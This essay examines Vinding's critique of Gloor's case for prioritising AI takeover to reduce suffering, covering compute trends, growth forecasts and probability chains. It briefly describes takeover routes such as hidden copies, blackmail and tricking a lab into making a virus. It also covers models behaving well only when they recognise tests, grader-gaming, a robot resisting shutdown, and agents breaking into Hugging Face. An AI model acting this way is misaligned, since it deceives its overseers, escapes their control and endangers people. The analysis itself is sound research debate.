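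Vinding saw no sign of explosive growth. The speed of the world's 500th fastest supercomputer grew exponentially from the early 1990s to 2010, and then growth slowed. He observed that by 2021, the 500 fastest machines together had less computing power than the fastest one alone would have had if the earlier trend had continued. The slowdown was real, but the list of the top 500 is a poor guide to AI, because companies choose whether to submit their machines and many of the largest AI data centres don't appear on it.

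### Compute and algorithms since 2018

Vinding acknowledged one trend that counted against his view. In 2018, OpenAI reported that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs was doubling about every three and a half months, or growing more than tenfold a year. Vinding replied that this growth "does not appear to have continued after 2018" and had been too expensive to last, citing DeepMind's losses of more than a billion dollars between 2016 and 2018.

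He had some reason to write this in June 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, had used at most about twice as much compute as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017. But the research group Epoch AI (2024), in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*, found that compute for the leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. By its estimates, GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, and xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, used about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. Growth did slow from its extraordinary pace of 2012 to 2018, but Vinding was wrong if he meant that rapid growth had ended. Companies sustained it by spending far more money to buy far more chips, even as Moore's law faltered.

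He also claimed that progress in software "seems largely determined by growth in hardware". In his critique he had argued that recent machine learning mostly consisted of old ideas that only became practical on modern computers. This is a fair description of neural networks in the 2010s but fits recent progress less well. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (December 2025) estimated that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach the same performance by a factor of about six each year.

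Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations in training. That is less than a fifth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, an older model. Kaplan added that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had usually been too high. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 may therefore be too high as well.

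Vinding's claim could still be true in another sense. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Compute has grown while algorithms have improved, so we can't tell from these figures how fast algorithms would improve if the supply of chips stopped growing. The figures show only that a company can make much better models without making its training runs much bigger. The important unknown for an explosion driven by software alone is how far AI researchers could get with a fixed stock of chips.

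### Faster AI and faster economic growth

World economic growth still looks much as Vinding expected. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.3 percent for 2026 and 3.2 percent for 2027. The World Bank, which weights countries differently and usually gives lower figures, forecast 2.6 percent for 2026. These forecasts might miss a sudden change, but growth of 30 percent a year, a common threshold for explosive growth, would be about ten times as fast.

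But steady GDP growth is weak evidence about AI progress. An AI company can improve its models with the chips it already has, while the rest of the economy has to build things, train staff and get permission to use new tools. When AI makes a service very cheap, people may also spend more on things that AI can't provide. In *The limits to explosive growth*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects an intelligence explosion and faster science, but doubts that advanced economies could sustain growth far above 3 percent a year.

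Vinding's argument from bottlenecks is more convincing for the economy than for AI research, but it still allows for a big economic change. Suppose AI could never do more than double the world's output, because half the work stayed as slow as it is now. If that doubling happened over ten years, on top of ordinary growth of 3 percent, the economy would grow by about 10 percent a year. That would be well above the peak growth rate of the 1960s, although growth would fall back afterwards.

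Vinding has estimated a less than 20 percent chance that self-improving AI will make the economy double in under a year. Someone could accept that estimate and still expect AI research to speed up tenfold, whether in one company or in many. Governments that waited for growth statistics to confirm such a speed-up might learn of it several generations of AI too late.

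## Whether AI takeover should come first for reducing suffering

Vinding doubts every step from faster AI research to an AI in charge of the world. Even with faster research, a system would have to become stronger than everyone who might stop it and pursue goals its makers never intended. For Gloor's argument to work, the system would also have to keep those goals.

### One system against everyone else

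Gloor lists ways a superintelligent AI might gain power. It could hide copies of itself on computers around the world, make a fortune on the stock market, blackmail leaders with hacked documents, or pose as the head of a biology lab and send the assistants instructions for making a virus. Vinding replies that other agents, including teams of people and programs, could do these things too, and asks why one system should be so much better at them. People who wanted to stop a rogue AI could build specialised software to do so, perhaps with better information and training than the AI had. He adds that a very clever system can still be ill-informed about threats to itself, and he doubts that an AI could seize the world's infrastructure without wrecking its productivity.

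Gloor warns that developers must get a superintelligent AI's goals right on the first try. Vinding thinks there would be no first try, because developers would already have tested many slightly weaker versions. This is a good reason not to expect a sudden jump in ability. But those tests are less reassuring if a system behaves well only because it recognises them as tests, a danger Gloor also describes.

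Competition between AI companies would support Vinding's case. If several companies keep pace with one another, none of their systems is likely to outmatch all the rest, and a rival's AI could help stop one that went wrong.

But even a lead of a few months could matter a lot if AI research sped up. And competition between evenly matched companies protects the public only if their AIs keep one another in check. Companies train their models in similar ways, so the models might fail in similar ways. Gloor adds that close competition tempts each team to give its AI riskier access to the internet and other resources. Close competition makes it less likely that a single AI will get far ahead of all the others, but it offers much less protection against losing control to many AIs at once.

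### Goals by default

Gloor claims that a superintelligent AI will be indifferent to human well-being by default. Vinding asks what "by default" means for a product that people build on purpose. Companies want software that does what their customers ask, and programmers already work hard on this. He thinks they will add abilities gradually and direct each one as they add it. For example, every version of DeepMind's Go program had the goal of winning, and the hard part was making it play better.

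He considers it a much greater risk that AI will serve humans faithfully and share their disregard for other animals. Leighton and Veldran (2026) similarly argue in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* that aligning powerful AI with present values could preserve society's moral blind spots and even lock them in.

Go is a convenient example for Vinding because its rules define winning exactly. No rule defines a helpful answer, so developers use a grader, often another AI model, to score a model's answers. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. But the grader can give high scores to answers that users don't want, and the model might learn to produce those answers.

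This possibility is a problem for Vinding's argument, because training could produce a model that departs from its users' wishes even when everyone involved wants a useful product. But a model that optimizes for its grader's approval is still very different from a spam filter that takes over the world.

Vinding could reply that developers will notice such problems and correct them as they go. How well this works depends on whether a model that behaves well in training also behaves well in unfamiliar situations, and no developer can test every such situation. Developers don't yet prevent every serious failure. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

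### The chess robot

Stephen Omohundro, whose work Gloor relies on, argued that a robot with the sole goal of playing good chess would try to gather resources and protect that goal from change. Vinding answers that the robot would need an enormous range of mental tools even to realise that resources might help. Building those tools is hard, he argues, and making them all serve one supreme goal would be harder still, perhaps impossible. Some parts of the robot would have their own subgoals, such as keeping the whole system running, and might override the chess goal if it got in the way. Vinding thinks drives compete in human minds in the same way, and that our "ultimate" goals are just the ones that usually win.

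In a footnote, Gloor also suggests that different parts of the human brain may have different goals, but he thinks AIs could be built differently. He expects competition to produce maximizers, systems for which a goal is never fully achieved. A chess program, for example, looks for the best move it can find, whereas most people often settle for an option that is good enough. But the chess program stops when its time runs out, and searching hard within one game is very different from using a galaxy's computing power to make sure of winning it.

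Vinding's reply weakens Gloor's claim about lasting goals more than it weakens his fear of takeover. A robot whose drive to keep running had overridden its interest in chess would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off, and governments full of rival factions have conquered their neighbours. But if internal conflict can change an AI's goals, choosing its first goals does not determine what happens over the next billion years. Vinding also cites Hanson's argument that competition would make even carefully protected AI values drift.

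### Multiplying eight probabilities

Vinding writes that Gloor's reasoning doesn't justify treating an AI that overpowers civilization as more likely than, "say, one in a thousand". This figure is his judgement of Gloor's argument, not the result of a calculation. At the end of the critique, he reaches a much lower figure by treating Gloor's case as eight steps, each of which depends on the one before, and multiplying their probabilities.

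| Whose credences | Chance of each step | Chance of all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Gloor's, as Vinding imagines them | 0.93 to 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Vinding's own | 0.01 to 0.4 | 0.00000004 |
| In between | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| Closer to Gloor's | 0.75 | 0.1 |

Vinding calls the numbers "more or less random", though he thinks their general range reflects the two men's views. He wants to show that even a reader who mostly agrees with Gloor could arrive at only a 10 percent chance. But he never names the eight steps, so readers can't check whether some overlap or replace his numbers with better ones. His own overall estimate is also 25,000 times smaller than one in a thousand, which suggests that multiplying the steps produced a much lower figure than his arguments support.

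Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 imagined six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50 percent chance at each, or about 2 percent overall. Yudkowsky thinks people who multiply probabilities this way rarely raise their estimates for the later stages enough, even though a candidate who has survived the first three is probably stronger than they thought.

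The same thing happens with Vinding's in-between figure of 0.004. If a reader thinks Gloor's supposed numbers and Vinding's are equally likely to be right, her overall probability should be the average of 0.77 and almost nothing, or about 0.39, which is roughly a hundred times Vinding's figure. Hers is higher because each step that happened would be evidence about whose numbers are right. The first step has a probability of 0.98 on Gloor's numbers and 0.1 on Vinding's, so if it happened, she would become 91 percent confident in Gloor's. She would then give the second step a 90 percent chance, whereas averaging the two estimates gives 63 percent. Even a reader who was 99 percent sure of Vinding's numbers would have an overall probability of about 0.008, nearly all of it from the chance that Gloor's are right.

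That doesn't make 0.39 a good forecast. It depends on the 0.77, a number Vinding invented on behalf of Gloor, who had called the arguments for an intelligence explosion speculative.

A chain can also miss other routes to the same result. If three independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of success, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Vinding acknowledges that the probability that Gloor's argument is correct isn't strictly the probability of his scenario. For instance, many AIs might take control together without any one outmatching the rest.

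Chains of this kind are still useful when their author spells out the steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did so in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), where he multiplied six probabilities and got about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070, so readers can see which premise they reject. A chain also sets an upper limit. If takeover requires a step with a 1 percent chance even after all the earlier steps have happened, the chain can't be more than 1 percent likely, however closely its steps are related. Vinding gives his third step a probability of 0.01, so it would have helped a lot to know what that step was.

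### Takeover or human-driven colonization

Vinding thinks a 10 percent chance of AI takeover would not justify letting takeover scenarios dominate efforts to reduce suffering, but it could easily be enough. The value of working on a scenario depends on how likely it is, how much suffering it would contain and how much of that suffering extra effort could prevent. If takeover had a 10 percent chance and would be a hundred times worse than the alternatives, it would account for over 90 percent of the expected suffering. Vinding therefore needs to show that other futures could be about as bad.

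Vinding's main alternative to AI takeover is human-driven colonization, in which humans direct a civilization that spreads through space using advanced machines. He points out that everything Gloor fears from an AI in space could also happen in this scenario, including suffering workers, cruel simulations and wars. The United States and China might carry their race for growth beyond Earth. The people who colonized the most would probably be those who most wanted to expand, and Vinding sees no reason why a rogue AI's spaceships should be much faster than theirs. If human-driven colonization were four times as likely as takeover and equally bad, and effort did as much good there, it would deserve four times the effort.

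Vinding offers less evidence that this future is likely than that AI takeover is unlikely. The two futures also overlap more than his contrast suggests, because people who colonized space would surely use AI for most of the work. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which Vinding founded with Tobias Baumann, similarly warns in *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* that states or companies could use AI to entrench their own power and values. Work on what AI systems will refuse to do, or on who may control them, could therefore reduce suffering in both futures.

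Gloor still puts AI first because he expects a few extreme outcomes to contain most of the suffering, and because he thinks an AI's goals would outlast any constitution. The first reason isn't specific to AI takeover, since human-driven colonization could also produce extreme outcomes.

Vinding also replies that many medium-stakes outcomes could matter more in total than a few extreme ones. For example, twenty possible outcomes, each with a 10 percent chance and 10 units of suffering, would together contribute 20 units of expected suffering, while one outcome with a 1 percent chance and 1,000 units would contribute 10. But if the extreme outcome contained a million units, it would contribute 10,000, far more than the other twenty combined. Since Gloor compares one planet with whole galaxies, Vinding's reply works only if people can do far more about the medium-sized problems, or if those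 problems are themselves very large.

Vinding observes that Christianity, Islam, liberalism and communism have shaped history at least as much as particular technologies have. Changing ideas may even be the best way to change how people use technology. In a later post, *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, he adds that technology may eventually reach the same physical limits whether humans or AIs are in charge. Values and institutions seem less settled in advance, so he suggests working on those. His argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that a small group can change values or institutions. Only a few companies train the leading AI models, and persuading them to change a training method may be easier than changing what a whole society cares about. But many people are already trying to influence those companies, and far fewer are trying to spread concern for suffering.

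Vinding also questions how altruists came to rank AI so highly. Many of the best-known people in AI safety place great value on human survival and human control. Someone who cares mainly about suffering can't simply adopt their priorities, because a takeover that ended humanity might not increase suffering.

Vinding thinks the aims he shares with Gloor, such as wider concern for suffering and for other species, become more important when we consider human-driven colonization, since human values would then guide the expansion directly. Gloor warns that spreading good values won't affect an AI's goals if researchers can't work out how to set them, and he suggests concentrating on the groups most likely to control advanced AI.

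### Vinding's later position

In his 2022 post on futures dominated by AI, Vinding shifts his main focus from whether AI will hold power to how different such futures could be. Humans might gradually upgrade their brains until most of their thinking was artificial, AIs might hold most of the power in an elected government, or one system might have total control. The change could take decades or centuries. Values could become locked in during a slow change as well as a fast one, and altruists might have a better chance of success in a slow one, with less risk of accidental harm.

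He also questions whether influencing one future ruler is the most efficient approach, because altruists would have to guess which system would win, and he thinks they could easily guess wrong. Laws, institutions and shared values can affect many systems at once. Altruists could also save money and build a movement, then act when they know more. Vinding doesn't claim that these strategies are certainly better, and he still considers technical AI safety and AI governance worthwhile.

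In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding (2024) applies this outlook to proposals to halt AI development until safety research catches up. He doesn't oppose campaigning for a pause, but he finds it highly uncertain that any realistic pause would do more good than harm, and he doubts that it is among the best ways to reduce suffering. He objects to framing the debate as if losing control to AI were bad and keeping human control were good. He cites Brian Tomasik, who is only 52 percent confident that human-controlled AI would, in expectation, lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI.

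If the possible benefit and the possible harm were equally large, odds of 52 to 48 would leave a net expected gain of 4 percent of that size. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to prevent takeover mainly to reduce suffering, but a much smaller one for what Vinding calls worst-case AI safety, which tries to stop AI from causing extreme suffering whoever is in control. He says this work may be more valuable than a pause, and cites Gloor among those who have written about it. He now thinks avoiding terrible futures under AI control is about as urgent as avoiding them under human control, which gives AI-controlled futures more weight than his figure of 0.00000004 would imply.

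The Center for Reducing Suffering also takes a middle position in its essay on whether to focus on AI, which recommends giving AI serious attention without letting it crowd out everything else. The essay favours researching neglected subjects such as artificial suffering and being ready to act more directly if events move fast. The center's *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* proposes assessing how well existing policy ideas, which often aim at national security or at preventing cyberattacks, would reduce suffering.

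Vinding's recent writing is mostly about other subjects. None of his EA Forum posts from January 2025 to May 2026 has a title about AI takeover, and his latest book, *Compassionate Purpose* (2026), is about personal development. But one essay, *Reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* (Vinding, 2025), bears on Gloor's claim that AI is the most lasting influence available. In it, he asks what altruists should do if they can't tell whether their actions will reduce suffering in the very long run. He doubts that the situation is quite so hopeless, but suggests that if it is, altruists could go by the consequences they can realistically assess. In one of his simple models, 99 percent of the value that people can influence lies within the next 700 years.

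A commenter replied that different time limits can favour opposite actions, and that any particular limit needs a reason behind it. Even if Vinding's 700-year limit is right, it removes only part of Gloor's argument. An AI's goals would no longer matter more for lasting a billion years, but a takeover this century would still fall well within the limit.
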